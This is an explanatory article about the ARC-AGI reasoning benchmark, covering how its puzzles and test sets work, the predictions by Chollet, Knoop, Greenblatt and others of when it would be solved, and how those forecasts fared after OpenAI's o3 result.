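# Forecasts, prediction markets and bets on when ARC-AGI would be solved

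## What is ARC-AGI, and what would count as solving it?

ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. He wanted a test that nobody could prepare a system for, so every puzzle follows its own rule, and neither the system nor its developers should have seen the test puzzles before. People find most of the puzzles easy. AI systems did badly on them for five years, until a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored above 85% in December 2024. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up an organisation called ARC Prize in 2024 to run a yearly contest on the benchmark. ARC Prize released a harder second version in March 2025 and a third, built from interactive games, in March 2026.

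People began to forecast when ARC-AGI would be solved because scores had stayed low for a long time and the contest offered a large prize for reaching a specific score. Some gave dates, some made bets, and others traded on prediction markets. They used "solved" to mean several different events, so whether a forecast was right can depend on which one the forecaster meant.

### One puzzle, step by step

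A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, typically shows the solver two to five examples. Each example has an input grid and an output grid of coloured cells, and the same hidden rule turns every input into its output. The solver must then produce the output for a new input grid.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a small example with two-by-two grids. The first input has a blue cell in the top left corner and three empty cells, and its output is all blue. The second has a yellow cell in the bottom left corner, and its output is all yellow. The third has a pink cell in the same corner, and its output is all pink. (The colours are arbitrary, since the files hold only numbers.) The new grid has one green cell, in the bottom right corner. Both the colour and the corner vary across the examples, so the rule cannot depend on a particular colour or corner. The rule is to fill the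 grid with the colour of the one coloured cell, so the answer is four green cells, although neither green nor that corner appeared in any example.

Real puzzles are larger. In Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the median grid is about nine cells by ten, and the largest is 30 by 30. The rules rely on concepts that Chollet considered close to innate in people, such as contact, counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects when something covers them. They require no language or facts about the world. In one puzzle, the solver fills in the missing part of a symmetrical pattern, and in another, the solver moves a red object until it touches a blue one.

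The solver has to choose the size of the output grid and the colour of every cell, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Chollet at first allowed three trials per puzzle, to allow for ambiguous puzzles and accidental mistakes. The contests allow two. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a program submits exactly two guesses for each test grid and gets the point if either matches.

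### Public, semi-private and private puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 has 400 easier puzzles for training and three other sets for measuring performance. The public evaluation set has another 400 puzzles, which anyone can download. The private set has 100 puzzles and is used only to test programs that run offline on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. This excludes commercial models such as GPT-4o, which run on their makers' servers. To test those models, ARC Prize added a semi-private set of 100 puzzles in mid-2024. It does not publish these puzzles, but it sends them to the companies' systems during testing.

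All three sets were meant to be equally hard, but while setting up a leaderboard for commercial models, ARC Prize discovered that they are not. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the winning program of the 2020 contest, by a competitor known as icecuber, solved 39% of the public puzzles and 17% of the semi-private ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 21% to 14%, and GPT-4o from 9% to 5%. A program that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had built around GPT-4o scored about the same on both (42% and 43%).

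ARC Prize listed four possible causes without choosing among them. The sets are small, so luck matters. Chollet made the public puzzles first and never calibrated their difficulty against the others. Developers may have fitted their programs to the public examples. And language models train on text from GitHub, where solutions to the public puzzles are freely available. Luck alone could move a score by several points. About 95% of the time, a system that solves 85% of such puzzles in the long run will score between about 78% and 92% on a set of 100. But icecuber's gap of 22 points is far too wide to be luck alone.

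The private set gives the cleanest measurement of the three, though repeated use has made it less reliable. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARC-AGI-2* that every contest from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 puzzles, and that contestants received about 10,000 scores on them. Each score leaks a little information about the hidden puzzles to anyone adjusting a program to raise it.

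Mixing up the sets can produce a false record, as happened in June 2024. Buck Shlegeris announced that his colleague Greenblatt had reached about 50% in a week's work, against a previous best of 34%. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) explained in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that the 50% came from a sample of 100 public puzzles and the 34% from the private set.

### Four events called "solving"

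The loosest of these events is a score of 85% on any of the sets, by any system, at any price. ARC Prize thought that too easy, because with unlimited computing power a program could try every combination of basic grid operations until one fitted the examples. In its review of the first year's contest, ARC Prize (2024) noted that the 2020 entrants had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, all using some variant of this brute-force search.

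A stricter criterion is a score of 85% under a cost limit. ARC Prize's second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, let entrants use the internet and any hardware, but capped the cost of a run at $10,000 and offered no prize money. That budget could still buy about a thousand times the computing power available to contest entries.

Winning the grand prize is the narrowest event that would count as solving ARC-AGI. It required a score of 85% on the private set from a program running on Kaggle. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *Day 1 Update* (2024), the program could use one P100 graphics processor for at most 12 hours, with no internet access. The winners also had to publish their code and methods. The prize was $500,000 at launch, and ARC Prize raised it to $600,000 in its three-month update (2024), to go to up to five teams that reached 85%. The organisers said from the start that if someone beat the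 benchmark in private, they would keep the prize open until someone reproduced the work in public. So a laboratory could pass 85% while the grand prize stayed unclaimed. Even within the contest, the MindsAI team had the best private-set score of 2024 but won nothing because it did not release its code.

That leaves "human-level performance", for which nobody ever fixed an official number.

Forecasting sites deal with such ambiguity through resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a question is settled. These do not always match the question's title. The AI researcher Jacob Pfau opened a Manifold market titled *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, but its criteria require a score of at least 85% on the private set, a threshold that stays fixed even if the organisers change their requirements. A team that passed 85% but kept its code secret would meet the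 criteria without claiming the prize. The organisers did change their requirements, and under ARC Prize's 2025 rules the grand prize depended on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Comparing prices across markets therefore requires checking each market's criteria.

### Where the 85% came from, and how well people do

The 85% threshold goes back to a 2021 study at New York University, in which online workers attempted 40 puzzles from the training set and got 83.8% right on average. ARC Prize's website at first presented 85% as the average human score on the public evaluation set. A reader objected that researchers had tested people only on the easier training puzzles, and the organisers corrected the claim a day after the launch. They called the target "somewhat arbitrary". They had considered 95% to 100%, but settled on 85% partly because of the published research and partly because it seemed high enough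 to count as a solution while allowing for flaws in the puzzles.

In September 2024, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) published better human data in *H-ARC*. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each person a few puzzles from the full training and public evaluation sets. About ten people attempted each evaluation puzzle. The results appear below with the other human figures.

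| People | Puzzles | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 2021 | 40 from the training set | 83.8% |
| Online workers (LeGris and colleagues) | 400 in the training set | 76.2% in three attempts, 72.6% in two |
| Online workers (LeGris and colleagues) | 400 in the public evaluation set | 64.2% in three attempts, 60.2% in two |
| Two testers recruited for the benchmark | The private set | 97% and 98% |

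The 64.2% average is uncertain. About a quarter of the people in the evaluation part quit before finishing, and LeGris and colleagues put the true average between 55.9% and 68.9%, depending on how those people would have done. The workers earned $10, plus a possible $1 bonus, so they may not have been very motivated. Still, 98.8% of the evaluation puzzles were solved by at least one person, which fits ARC Prize's claim that people can solve all of them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also reports that the two testers solved every private puzzle between them. But two people are a small sample, and Chollet and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that ARC-AGI-1 never had an official human score for its hidden puzzles, measured under consistent conditions.

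"Human-level" could therefore mean anything from about 60% to 98%. In the 2024 season, a joint entry by the MARA and MIT teams scored 62.8% on the public evaluation set, above the 60.2% average for online workers given two attempts. On the most lenient reading, then, AI had reached human level on the public puzzles before OpenAI announced o3, but no one who spoke of solving ARC-AGI seems to have meant a score that low. The 85% target falls between the scores of the average online worker and a capable, attentive person, and is best treated as a convention.

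### The scores up to June 2024

Kaggle hosted the first contest in 2020, with $20,000 in prizes. Icecuber's winning program solved about 20% of the private set by searching through combinations of grid operations. Lab42, a non-profit AI laboratory in Davos, then ran two more contests with Chollet, the ARCathons of 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. According to Mitchell, the best private-set score did not rise for a few years after the 2020 contest, until MindsAI reached 34% in 2023. The team trained a language model on many artificial puzzles, then trained it a little more on the examples of each new puzzle before it answered. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), a paper from the team, says that an early version of this method won the 2023 ARCathon.

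Even that gain somewhat overstates the progress made over the period. Mitchell notes that a combination of the two best programs from 2020 would already have scored 31%. When the organisers opened the new contest on 11 June 2024, they wrote in *Announcing ARC Prize* (ARC Prize, 2024) that progress was slowing down.

A forecaster who drew a straight line that month through 20% in mid-2020 and 34% in mid-2024 would have projected a gain of 3.5 points a year, with scores reaching about 36% at the end of 2024 and 85% in 2039. Ending the line in 2023, when MindsAI set the record, makes it steeper and moves the 85% date up to about 2034. An S-shaped curve, which rises faster in the middle of the scale, reaches 85% in late 2037. None of these projections puts a solution near 2024 or 2025.

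A line through two points is weak evidence, and these points came from a small field. Mitchell's impression was that most people in AI barely knew the benchmark existed. Total prize money before 2024 was $220,000, and the 2023 entries ran for only five hours on a weaker processor than the P100. The slow climb could mean that the puzzles were very hard for the methods of the day, or that few people had tried hard with decent hardware. Chollet and Knoop favoured the first explanation because companies had scaled up their basic language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best score still hovered around 34%. If the second was right, a million-dollar prize might raise the score quickly. In June 2024 the line wasn't enough to tell which explanation was right, but it was a reasonable default, and a forecaster who expected 85% within a year or two was predicting a sharp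 break from it.

### How to read the forecasts

Much of what people expected is recorded only as numbers on forecasting sites. On Manifold, traders use a play currency to buy and sell shares. A YES share pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price works as a probability. A stored copy of Pfau's market, dated 16 December 2024, shows a probability of 49% and 202 traders. A trader who believed the chance was 60% could pay 0.49 for a share they expected to be worth 0.60 on average, and the purchase would raise the price slightly. The price reflects traders' views weighted by how much they stake, so in a market with a dozen traders it may mainly reflect the views of one or two people.

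Other platforms, most notably Metaculus, ask forecasters for a range of dates and combine the answers. The community median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening according to the combined forecast, and the lower and upper quartiles are the dates for 25% and 75%. If the lower quartile is the start of 2027, the median the start of 2030 and the upper quartile the start of 2038, the community gives a 25% chance to dates before 2027 and another 25% to 2038 or later. An event in 2025 would come about five years before the median, but it would not refute the forecast, because a one-in-four chance had been given to dates that early.

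The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 (0.9 squared) if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Surprisal measures how unexpected an outcome was. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, expressed in bits. An outcome given a 25% chance has a surprisal of 2 bits, the same as two heads in a row from a fair coin. Surprisal distinguishes between confident mistakes much more sharply than the Brier score does. If an event happens, forecasters who gave it 10% and 1% get similar Brier scores, 0.81 and 0.98, but the second forecaster's surprisal is twice the first's,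 at 6.6 bits compared with 3.3.

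## What did the benchmark's creators expect before o3?

Chollet and Knoop said publicly several times in 2024 that they expected ARC-AGI-1 to last for years, but they rarely gave a date. More often they claimed that a language model would not solve the benchmark just by getting bigger and training on more text. A dated forecast can be checked when the date arrives, but this claim fails only if such a model succeeds, and people can disagree about whether a given system counts as one, as they did after o3.

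### A prediction about method, 2019 and 2020

Chollet's earliest prediction was about how the benchmark would be solved. When he released it in 2019, he suggested treating each puzzle as a request for a short computer program, according to *ARC Prize 2024*, a retrospective account by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025). Researchers call this approach program synthesis, and icecuber's search through combinations of grid operations was a simple form of it.

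The difficulty is the number of candidate programs. With 100 basic operations, there are a million possible three-step programs and ten billion five-step ones. Chollet thought a neural network could supply the intuition about which to try first, much as a chess player calculates only a few promising moves.

Half of this prediction soon came true. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, the notes from a talk they gave in October, Knoop and Chollet (2024) recall that Chollet expected program synthesis to win the 2020 contest, and that every winning entry used it. No entry based on deep learning scored above 1%. The 2020 programs searched by brute force, without a neural network to guide them, so the contest did not test the other half of the prediction.

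### The launch in June 2024

In its launch announcement of 11 June 2024, ARC Prize wrote, "More scale will not enable LLMs [large language models] to learn new skills." It said progress would need new architectures or algorithms that let a system learn at test time, that is, while working on a puzzle it has never seen.

In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a podcast interview released the same day, Dwarkesh Patel asked why the biggest model of the following year would not master the test. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year, though he would not rule it out. Knoop did not expect anyone to win the grand prize in 2024, and his prior was that the benchmark would take years to solve.

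Neither man gave a probability, so nobody can score these forecasts properly. If "pretty skeptical" meant a 5% to 20% chance that a language model would score 80% within the year, that outcome would have a surprisal of 2.3 to 4.3 bits. o3 passed 80% in six months, if o3 counts as a language model.

Chollet's scepticism came from his view of language models as large stores of small programs, absorbed from the training text. Given a prompt, a model retrieves a program that fits and applies it. This works well on exams, where the questions resemble earlier ones, but badly on puzzles with new rules.

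His example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine. A model that had learned the general rule would handle all three equally well.

Patel pointed out, as an apparent counterexample, that MindsAI held the private-set record with a small language model. Chollet replied that such models scored 1% or 2% without extra training on each new puzzle's examples. He thought the result supported his view, because the record score came from this adaptation at test time.

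Patel also pointed to other benchmarks, such as MMLU and MATH, whose creators had meant them to stay hard for a long time. Scores had risen slowly at first, then quickly reached the top. Chollet called it an empirical question whether ARC scores would do the same.

In hindsight, the most important exchange was about how hard it would be to add deliberate reasoning to models. Patel said he had friends who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a couple of years but agreed that scale alone was not enough. They thought the laboratories would add this reasoning fairly easily through reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. Chollet thought it was "the very hard and unobvious part".

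Both sides accepted that the models of the day were missing something, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to add. They got an answer three months later, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained in roughly the way Patel's friends described.

About four weeks after the launch, Knoop was more specific in another podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize*. He again expected the benchmark to take several years. His best guess was that a model with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 lines of code would solve it, which would make the winning system much smaller than the leading commercial models. He also expected high scores to appear first on ARC-AGI-Pub, where compute was plentiful, and then in the private contest as competitors learned to match them with less compute.

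### The prize as a wager

Three months into the contest, ARC Prize described the prize as more than a million dollars offered to disprove its own hypothesis that AGI needed new ideas. If existing methods were enough, somebody would presumably combine them and collect $500,000. Each month that nobody did would strengthen the case that something was missing. Knoop had promised in the interview with Patel to raise the prize if the benchmark remained unsolved for three months, and the organisers raised it on 17 September 2024.

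This was an odd bet, because a team with a new idea would also have won the money, and its win would have confirmed the hypothesis. The lack of a winner was the informative outcome, and how informative it was depends on how soon one should have expected a winner if existing methods were good enough.

In its September 2024 update, ARC Prize concluded that existing approaches were insufficient. Three months without a winner may have been only modest evidence for this. Suppose a reader in June thought there was a 50% chance that new ideas were needed, and that some team had a 30% chance of winning within three months if they weren't needed and no chance if they were. When September arrived with no winner, the reader's confidence that new ideas were needed should have risen only to about 59%.

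The unclaimed prize mostly showed what small, open systems could do on little hardware, because commercial models could not enter the contest and a large laboratory had little reason to publish a valuable method for $600,000. Chollet told Patel that big laboratories had tried the benchmark and kept quiet because their results were poor. If true, this was some evidence about those laboratories' systems too.

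In June, Knoop said that a closed model scoring around 50% would probably persuade him and Chollet to allow more compute in the contest. He did not say that it would make them doubt the hypothesis.

### How they read o1

The September update reported that MindsAI had raised the best private score from 34% to 46%. Of 921 teams, only 17 had beaten the 26% that anyone could get by submitting freely available code, and only four had reached 30%. ARC Prize predicted that the approaches then in use would not reach 85% on their own.

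By that time the organisers had also tested o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It scored 21% on the public evaluation set, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 18% on the semi-private set.

In the October talk, Knoop called o1 the biggest real improvement in generalisation in a commercial model since GPT-2 in 2019, and "not just another frontier LLM". But he argued that it still belonged to the old paradigm. He said that o1 had memorised reasoning where earlier models had memorised answers, and that OpenAI had still improved it by putting more into its training. He then listed o1 among the existing approaches that could not beat the benchmark.

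The same talk included most of the evidence needed to make a different forecast. OpenAI had published a chart showing that o1's accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time its computing time per question was multiplied by the same factor. Knoop pointed out that any single score for o1 therefore depended on how much compute OpenAI had chosen to give it. He had seen the same pattern on ARC-AGI with Greenblatt's GPT-4o system, which reached 43% by generating 2,048 candidate programs per puzzle.

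Knoop estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. Getting from 2,048 programs to 100 million takes between 15 and 16 doublings, so his estimate implies a gain of about 2.7 points per doubling. Chollet and colleagues put the cost at several million dollars for 100 puzzles. Knoop acknowledged that a big enough data centre could do it, but he set the possibility aside because he did not regard search on that scale as intelligence.

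That may be a good reason to deny that such a system would be AGI, but not to expect the score to stay low. A model that needed fewer attempts than GPT-4o would reduce the cost, and o1 was a sign that such models were coming. This is much easier to see in hindsight, and the step from 18% to 85% was still enormous. But Knoop and Chollet forecast something else even though they already had a route to 85% and an estimate of its cost.

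Knoop repeated that he expected no grand prize winner in 2024. He predicted that the solution would come from an outsider, not "a commercial lab training massive models". Chollet said that people would solve the benchmark "within a few years", with a system built directly on his ideas about combining deep learning and program search. OpenAI announced o3 eight weeks after the talk.

Chollet's prediction of a few years was not strictly wrong, since o3's result came within that time, but hardly anyone in the audience can have expected it in eight weeks. Knoop's prediction about outsiders did worse if solving the benchmark means scoring 85%, because a commercial laboratory with a massive model got there first. If it means winning the grand prize, o3 left the prediction unsettled because it could not have entered.

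### The result of the 2024 contest

The contest closed on 10 November 2024, after 1,430 teams had made 17,789 submissions. The ARChitects won with 53.5% on the private set, and MindsAI's ineligible entry scored 55.5%. Knoop's forecast for the year was therefore right by a margin of almost 30 points. Both teams trained their models further on each puzzle's examples, the step Chollet had singled out in June.

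Still, the best score had risen by more than 21 points in five months, after gaining 14 in the previous four years. At the recent pace, it would have reached 85% in June 2025. That projection deserves little weight, because a new prize attracts a burst of entries and the last puzzles are usually the hardest. But the trend was no longer strong evidence that a solution was several years away.

The best score on ARC-AGI-Pub, 53.6%, was almost the same as the best contest scores, even though ARC-AGI-Pub allowed far more compute. Chollet and colleagues inferred that better algorithms mattered a great deal and that massive compute might not be necessary to beat the benchmark. They may well be right, but this left open whether massive compute would be sufficient when combined with a better model, and o3 soon suggested that it would.

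In early December, ARC Prize (2024) announced the winners and called the fact that the benchmark was still unbeaten "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". OpenAI probably had a solution by then, since it presented o3's results on 20 December.

Chollet and colleagues also predicted that every frontier AI system would adopt program synthesis or similar search at test time within 12 to 24 months. This forecast was bolder and more useful than most of those above. But the text containing it dates from January 2025, when they already knew about o3, so it deserves less credit than it would have a month earlier.

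### Did o3 refute Chollet?

The version of o3 tested in December scored 75.7% on the semi-private set in its cheaper configuration and 87.5% in its more expensive one. Critics could cite the launch announcement against the people who wrote it.

Their case starts with OpenAI staff's statement that o3 came from scaling up reinforcement learning beyond o1. On this account, o3 was a language model that produced text one piece at a time, like its predecessor, but with more reinforcement learning. In October Knoop had listed o1's approach among those that could not beat ARC-AGI, and two months later o3 passed 85%. Someone who had listened to both men throughout 2024 would have thought the big laboratories were stuck on this benchmark, and would have been badly surprised by the result.

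Chollet replied that o3 was not the kind of system he had been talking about. OpenAI had not published how o3 worked, but in his write-up of the result he guessed that it searches through many possible chains of thought at test time, perhaps using a second model to pick out the promising ones. Each chain is a sort of program written in ordinary language. If so, o3 uses deep learning to guide a search over programs, which Chollet had been recommending since 2019. The older approach of training bigger models on more text had got GPT-4o to 5% on the semi-private set.

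He could have given this reply about any system that passed, and if no successful system ever counts as a "plain" language model, the claim can never fail. But he did not invent the distinction to explain o3 away. ARC Prize had tied its claim to learning at test time on the day of the launch, and its winners' announcement, made before o3 was public, described o1 as moving beyond pure deep learning by taking in ideas from program search. The October talk does weaken his case, because in it Knoop treated o1 as something new when praising it and as more of the same when predicting that it would fail.

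In its expensive configuration, o3 produced 1,024 samples per puzzle, but it scored 75.7% with only six. Most of its lead over o1-preview therefore came from within a single chain of thought, where the model can try an idea, detect a mistake and go back. Chollet calls this search, but it could also be described as a language model writing out its reasoning.

By the end of 2024, no model that relied on scaled-up pre-training alone had come close to 85%, so the narrow form of the claim held up. Chollet had correctly identified a missing ingredient, but the forecast that went with the claim was wrong because he greatly overestimated how long the laboratories would need to find a version of it.

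### What Chollet had conceded in advance

In June 2024, Patel asked Chollet what a high score would prove. Chollet said he would first want to know how the system had achieved it. He would discount the score if someone had trained a model on millions of generated puzzles similar to ARC's, because enough of them would overlap with the hidden test that the model could succeed by memorization.

Patel then asked whether a model that reached 80% within a year would mean that AI was on track for AGI. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet answered, as long as nobody had trained it on material designed to anticipate the test. He later said that the right kind of solution would not necessarily be AGI but would probably be a huge milestone on the way. Before changing his mind about language models in general, he wanted to see many cases of a model adapting to tasks that were new to it, more than any one benchmark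 can provide.

OpenAI had trained o3 on part of the public training set. That alone does not break Chollet's condition, because he made those puzzles to teach solvers the format and the basic concepts.

He largely stood by his concession, calling o3 a genuine breakthrough and not dismissing its score as memorisation. On 6 January 2025 he wrote on Bluesky that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but gave little indication of how close a system was to human intelligence. Two days later, in a statement from ARC Prize (2025), he and Knoop wrote that much work remained before AGI, since many things were still easy for people and hard for AI.

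This was more guarded than "quite possibly, yes". At the launch, ARC Prize had called the benchmark the only test that measured general intelligence, and by January Chollet was calling it the most basic test of fluid intelligence he could design. The claims had become more modest, but by less than those two descriptions suggest. Chollet had already told Patel in June that the benchmark was flawed and that solving it would not necessarily amount to AGI, and a few weeks later Knoop had described the puzzles as a minimal reproduction of general intelligence.

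## What did other researchers predict, and who bet?

Ryan Greenblatt publicly challenged Chollet and Knoop's forecasts about a week after they launched the prize. His colleague Buck Shlegeris, who had been discussing ARC-AGI with Patel, had told him that a language model could surely beat the existing record. Greenblatt spent about six days and some $40,000 in GPT-4o fees on the attempt. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) reported a score of 50% on 100 of the public evaluation puzzles and gave five forecasts with probabilities. No other researcher outside ARC Prize seems to have published forecasts as specific before o3.

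### Thousands of programs per puzzle

Greenblatt asked GPT-4o for a short Python program that would turn each example's input into its output, rather than for the answer grid itself. A computer can check such a program by running it on the examples, so one correct program in several thousand attempts may be enough.

GPT-4o received every grid as both a picture and text. The text listed the cells of each colour and grouped touching cells into shapes. If the input and output grids were the same size, the text could also list the cells that had changed. The prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning that Greenblatt had written by hand. It was about 30,000 tokens (fragments of words) long. Melanie Mitchell compares this to a 50-page master's thesis in her critique, *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*.

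GPT-4o first wrote about 5,000 programs for each puzzle. Greenblatt's software picked the 12 whose output came closest to the correct grids and showed GPT-4o each program's output next to the correct one. GPT-4o then wrote about 3,000 corrected versions. The software ran the programs that got every example right on the new grid and submitted their three most common answers as its guesses.

| Setup | Programs per puzzle | Score |
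|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, plus revision | about 8,160 | 50% |

The revision step surprised Greenblatt most. It fixed about a fifth of the 63% of puzzles the system was still getting wrong, which raised the score by about 13 percentage points. He estimated that reaching 50% without revision would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle with the best prompt and 1.5 million with the first. By his estimates, six days of tinkering improved the result as much as a nearly 200-fold increase in computing would have.

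### Was 50% a record?

Greenblatt had compared his public score with MindsAI's 34% on the private set. Readers soon told him that MindsAI's program had scored about 52% on the public set. He agreed that this was the fairer comparison and wrote that he would not have claimed a record if he had known.

One reader expected Greenblatt's system to score well below 50% on hidden puzzles. When ARC Prize tested it, the score fell to 42% or 43% on both the hidden and the public puzzles, so the hidden puzzles did not cause the drop. Most of the drop probably came from a stricter rule and a smaller run. By Greenblatt's own figures, allowing two guesses per puzzle instead of three lowers the score by two points. The verified run also used 2,048 programs instead of about 8,000, which would lower the score by about five or six more.

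The matching scores also eased the worry that GPT-4o had memorised public solutions from its training data. If memorised answers had contributed much, the semi-private score should have been noticeably lower. But with only 100 semi-private puzzles, a gap of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

### Search, abstraction and learning

Mitchell objected to the confusion between sets, but her deeper objection was to Greenblatt's method. She values ARC as a test of humanlike abstraction, and she doubted that the method involved any. She compared it to chess computers, which examine huge numbers of positions, whereas good human players search little because they understand the kind of position they face. In her view, the better a solver is at abstraction, the less it needs to search.

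She also worried about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. A $500,000 prize gives people a strong reason to find whatever raises the score. She thought MindsAI's rise from 34% to 43% during 2024 came largely from more computing power. She suggested continually changing the hidden puzzles.

Mitchell gave no date or probability for a solution. She accepted that more programs, better prompts or more revision might well raise the score, so she and Greenblatt disagreed mainly about what a high score would mean. By her criterion, o3 was an improvement, since it needed only six attempts per puzzle to beat a program that had made thousands. However, some of the search may have moved into o3's chains of thought.

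Several readers of Greenblatt's post argued that the intelligence was mostly his. He had studied the benchmark, designed the text descriptions and written the examples, none of which would help GPT-4o with a different kind of problem. Greenblatt replied that we credit engineers with their work even though they need schools and design software. His reply seems right about the individual programs, which GPT-4o did write. It is less convincing as a defence of using the 50% score to measure the model, because GPT-4o scored only 9% on the public set with minimal prompting.

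Greenblatt also used his result against Chollet's view that language models do not learn while they work. He argued that at least one of these statements must be false:

- Scoring 50% requires at least a little learning on each puzzle.
- Picking the best of several thousand programs does not count as learning.
- Language models never learn at the time of use.

He rejected the last statement, reasoning that picking the best of 6,000 random programs would solve nothing, so GPT-4o must have been using the examples to aim its programs roughly in the right direction. Someone who shares Chollet's view could instead reject the statement about picking programs and count the search as the part that adapts to the puzzle.

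In the comments, another reader defended Chollet along those lines, arguing that a language model combined with software that runs and checks its programs was already the hybrid of deep learning and program search that Chollet recommended. Greenblatt answered that if any use of Python qualifies, the claim that hybrids are necessary has little content. As a test, the reader then proposed giving the puzzles to a language model as prompts. If the answers it returned scored highly, hybrids would not be necessary.

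That was a clear criterion, set six months before o3. The o3 result meets it if o3 simply writes out its reasoning and then its answer, but not if it searches the way Chollet guessed.

### What a larger budget would buy

Before revision, each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points. Greenblatt projected that his full method would reach 70% with about 2 million programs per puzzle, assuming revision still fixed a fifth of the remaining errors. The 70% was his guess at how an ordinary online worker would score, which nobody had yet measured. LeGris and colleagues later found an average of 64.2% in three attempts. His method would reach that score with roughly 300,000 programs on the same projection, so it was closer to the average worker than he thought.

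Extending the line to 85% gives between 100 and 200 million programs, consistent with Knoop's October estimate of more than 100 million. That is about 14 doublings beyond the 8,000 Greenblatt had used, or roughly 16,000 times as many.

This extends the line further than Greenblatt trusted it. The line can't continue forever, since it would eventually pass 100%. He also tried a curve that levels off, but it fitted the existing data slightly worse. He thought both would probably fail before ten more doublings.

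The curve therefore gave little reason to expect that running GPT-4o for longer would solve ARC-AGI soon. The improvements in method were more encouraging. Revision increased the number of programs by about 60%, but raised the score as much as doubling that number four or five times would have. Greenblatt had also listed weaknesses that had little to do with reasoning. GPT-4o could not read the colours in a picture of a grid larger than 12 by 12, it often miscounted by one when writing code, and it seemed to get worse once its prompt passed 32,000 to 40,000 tokens. A newer model might fix all of these at once.

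### Five forecasts with probabilities

Greenblatt's forecasts concern what certain people or models could do. By "the test set" he meant the public evaluation set.

| Forecast, June 2024 | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three top engineers with $10 million of compute and a year could use GPT-4o to beat the typical online worker, for under $100 per puzzle | 70% | Condition never tested |
| The same team could reach 85% | 35% | Condition never tested |
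| Greenblatt's method, run on a next-generation model with much better vision, would beat the typical online worker | 60% | Condition never tested |
| The same method and model would reach 85% | 30% | Condition never tested |
| Next-generation multimodal models will be able to substantially advance performance | 80% | True if o3 counts as one |

The 70% and 35% forecasts assumed that the engineers could train GPT-4o further, both on worked examples and by reinforcement learning. Nobody announced a project on those terms, so neither forecast can be properly scored, though there is some indirect evidence.

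The joint entry from the MARA and MIT teams favours the 70% forecast, because it slightly outscored the average online worker on the public set. ARC Prize reports that the MIT method used a model with only 8 billion parameters, and that it performed better after training on 400,000 artificial puzzles made by a team at Cornell. The leaderboard's $10,000 cap also kept the cost within $100 per puzzle. If two research teams could reach that score in a few months with a small model, three top engineers with $10 million and GPT-4o probably could have too. But the joint entry scored only 47.5% on the semi-private set, so this conclusion may not hold for hidden puzzles.

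The evidence on the 35% forecast comes from o3 and is harder to interpret. In a comment added after the o3 result, Greenblatt put the cheaper configuration at about $20 per puzzle. The configuration that reached 87.5% used 172 times as much compute, according to Chollet's statement that day, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reposted. At the same price for compute, that is about $3,400 per puzzle. If the score rises steadily with each doubling of compute between those two points, o3 would reach about 79% on the semi-private set at $100 per puzzle and 85% at around $1,200.

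Greenblatt concluded that o3 fell short of 85% at his price limit, but that he should probably have given a higher probability than 35%. He thought OpenAI had spent far less than $10 million and a year of three researchers' time on ARC-AGI in particular, although o3 also drew on much other training. The forecast also required the model to be built from GPT-4o, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether o3 was.

 

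The 60% and 30% forecasts depended on a model such as GPT-5 scoring above 85% on the hard part of Vibe-Eval, a benchmark of questions about images. Nobody seems to have published results from running Greenblatt's program on such a model. There was soon less reason to try, because o3 passed 85% on ARC-AGI without his prompts or revision step. Reasoning models are also slow for a method that needs thousands of attempts. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o1 models in September 2024, one pass through the 400 public puzzles took 70 hours, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o.

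Greenblatt judged the remaining forecast, made at 80%, clearly true if o3 counts as a next-generation multimodal model, and thought o1 had arguably made it true already. The case for o1 is weak, since o1-preview only matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public set, but o3 is strong evidence because it beat the best earlier leaderboard score by more than 20 points even in its cheaper configuration. If counted as true, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.04 and a surprisal of 0.3 bits. One success at 80% is very little evidence of a forecaster's calibration, and the word "substantially" in the forecast left a lot open to interpretation.

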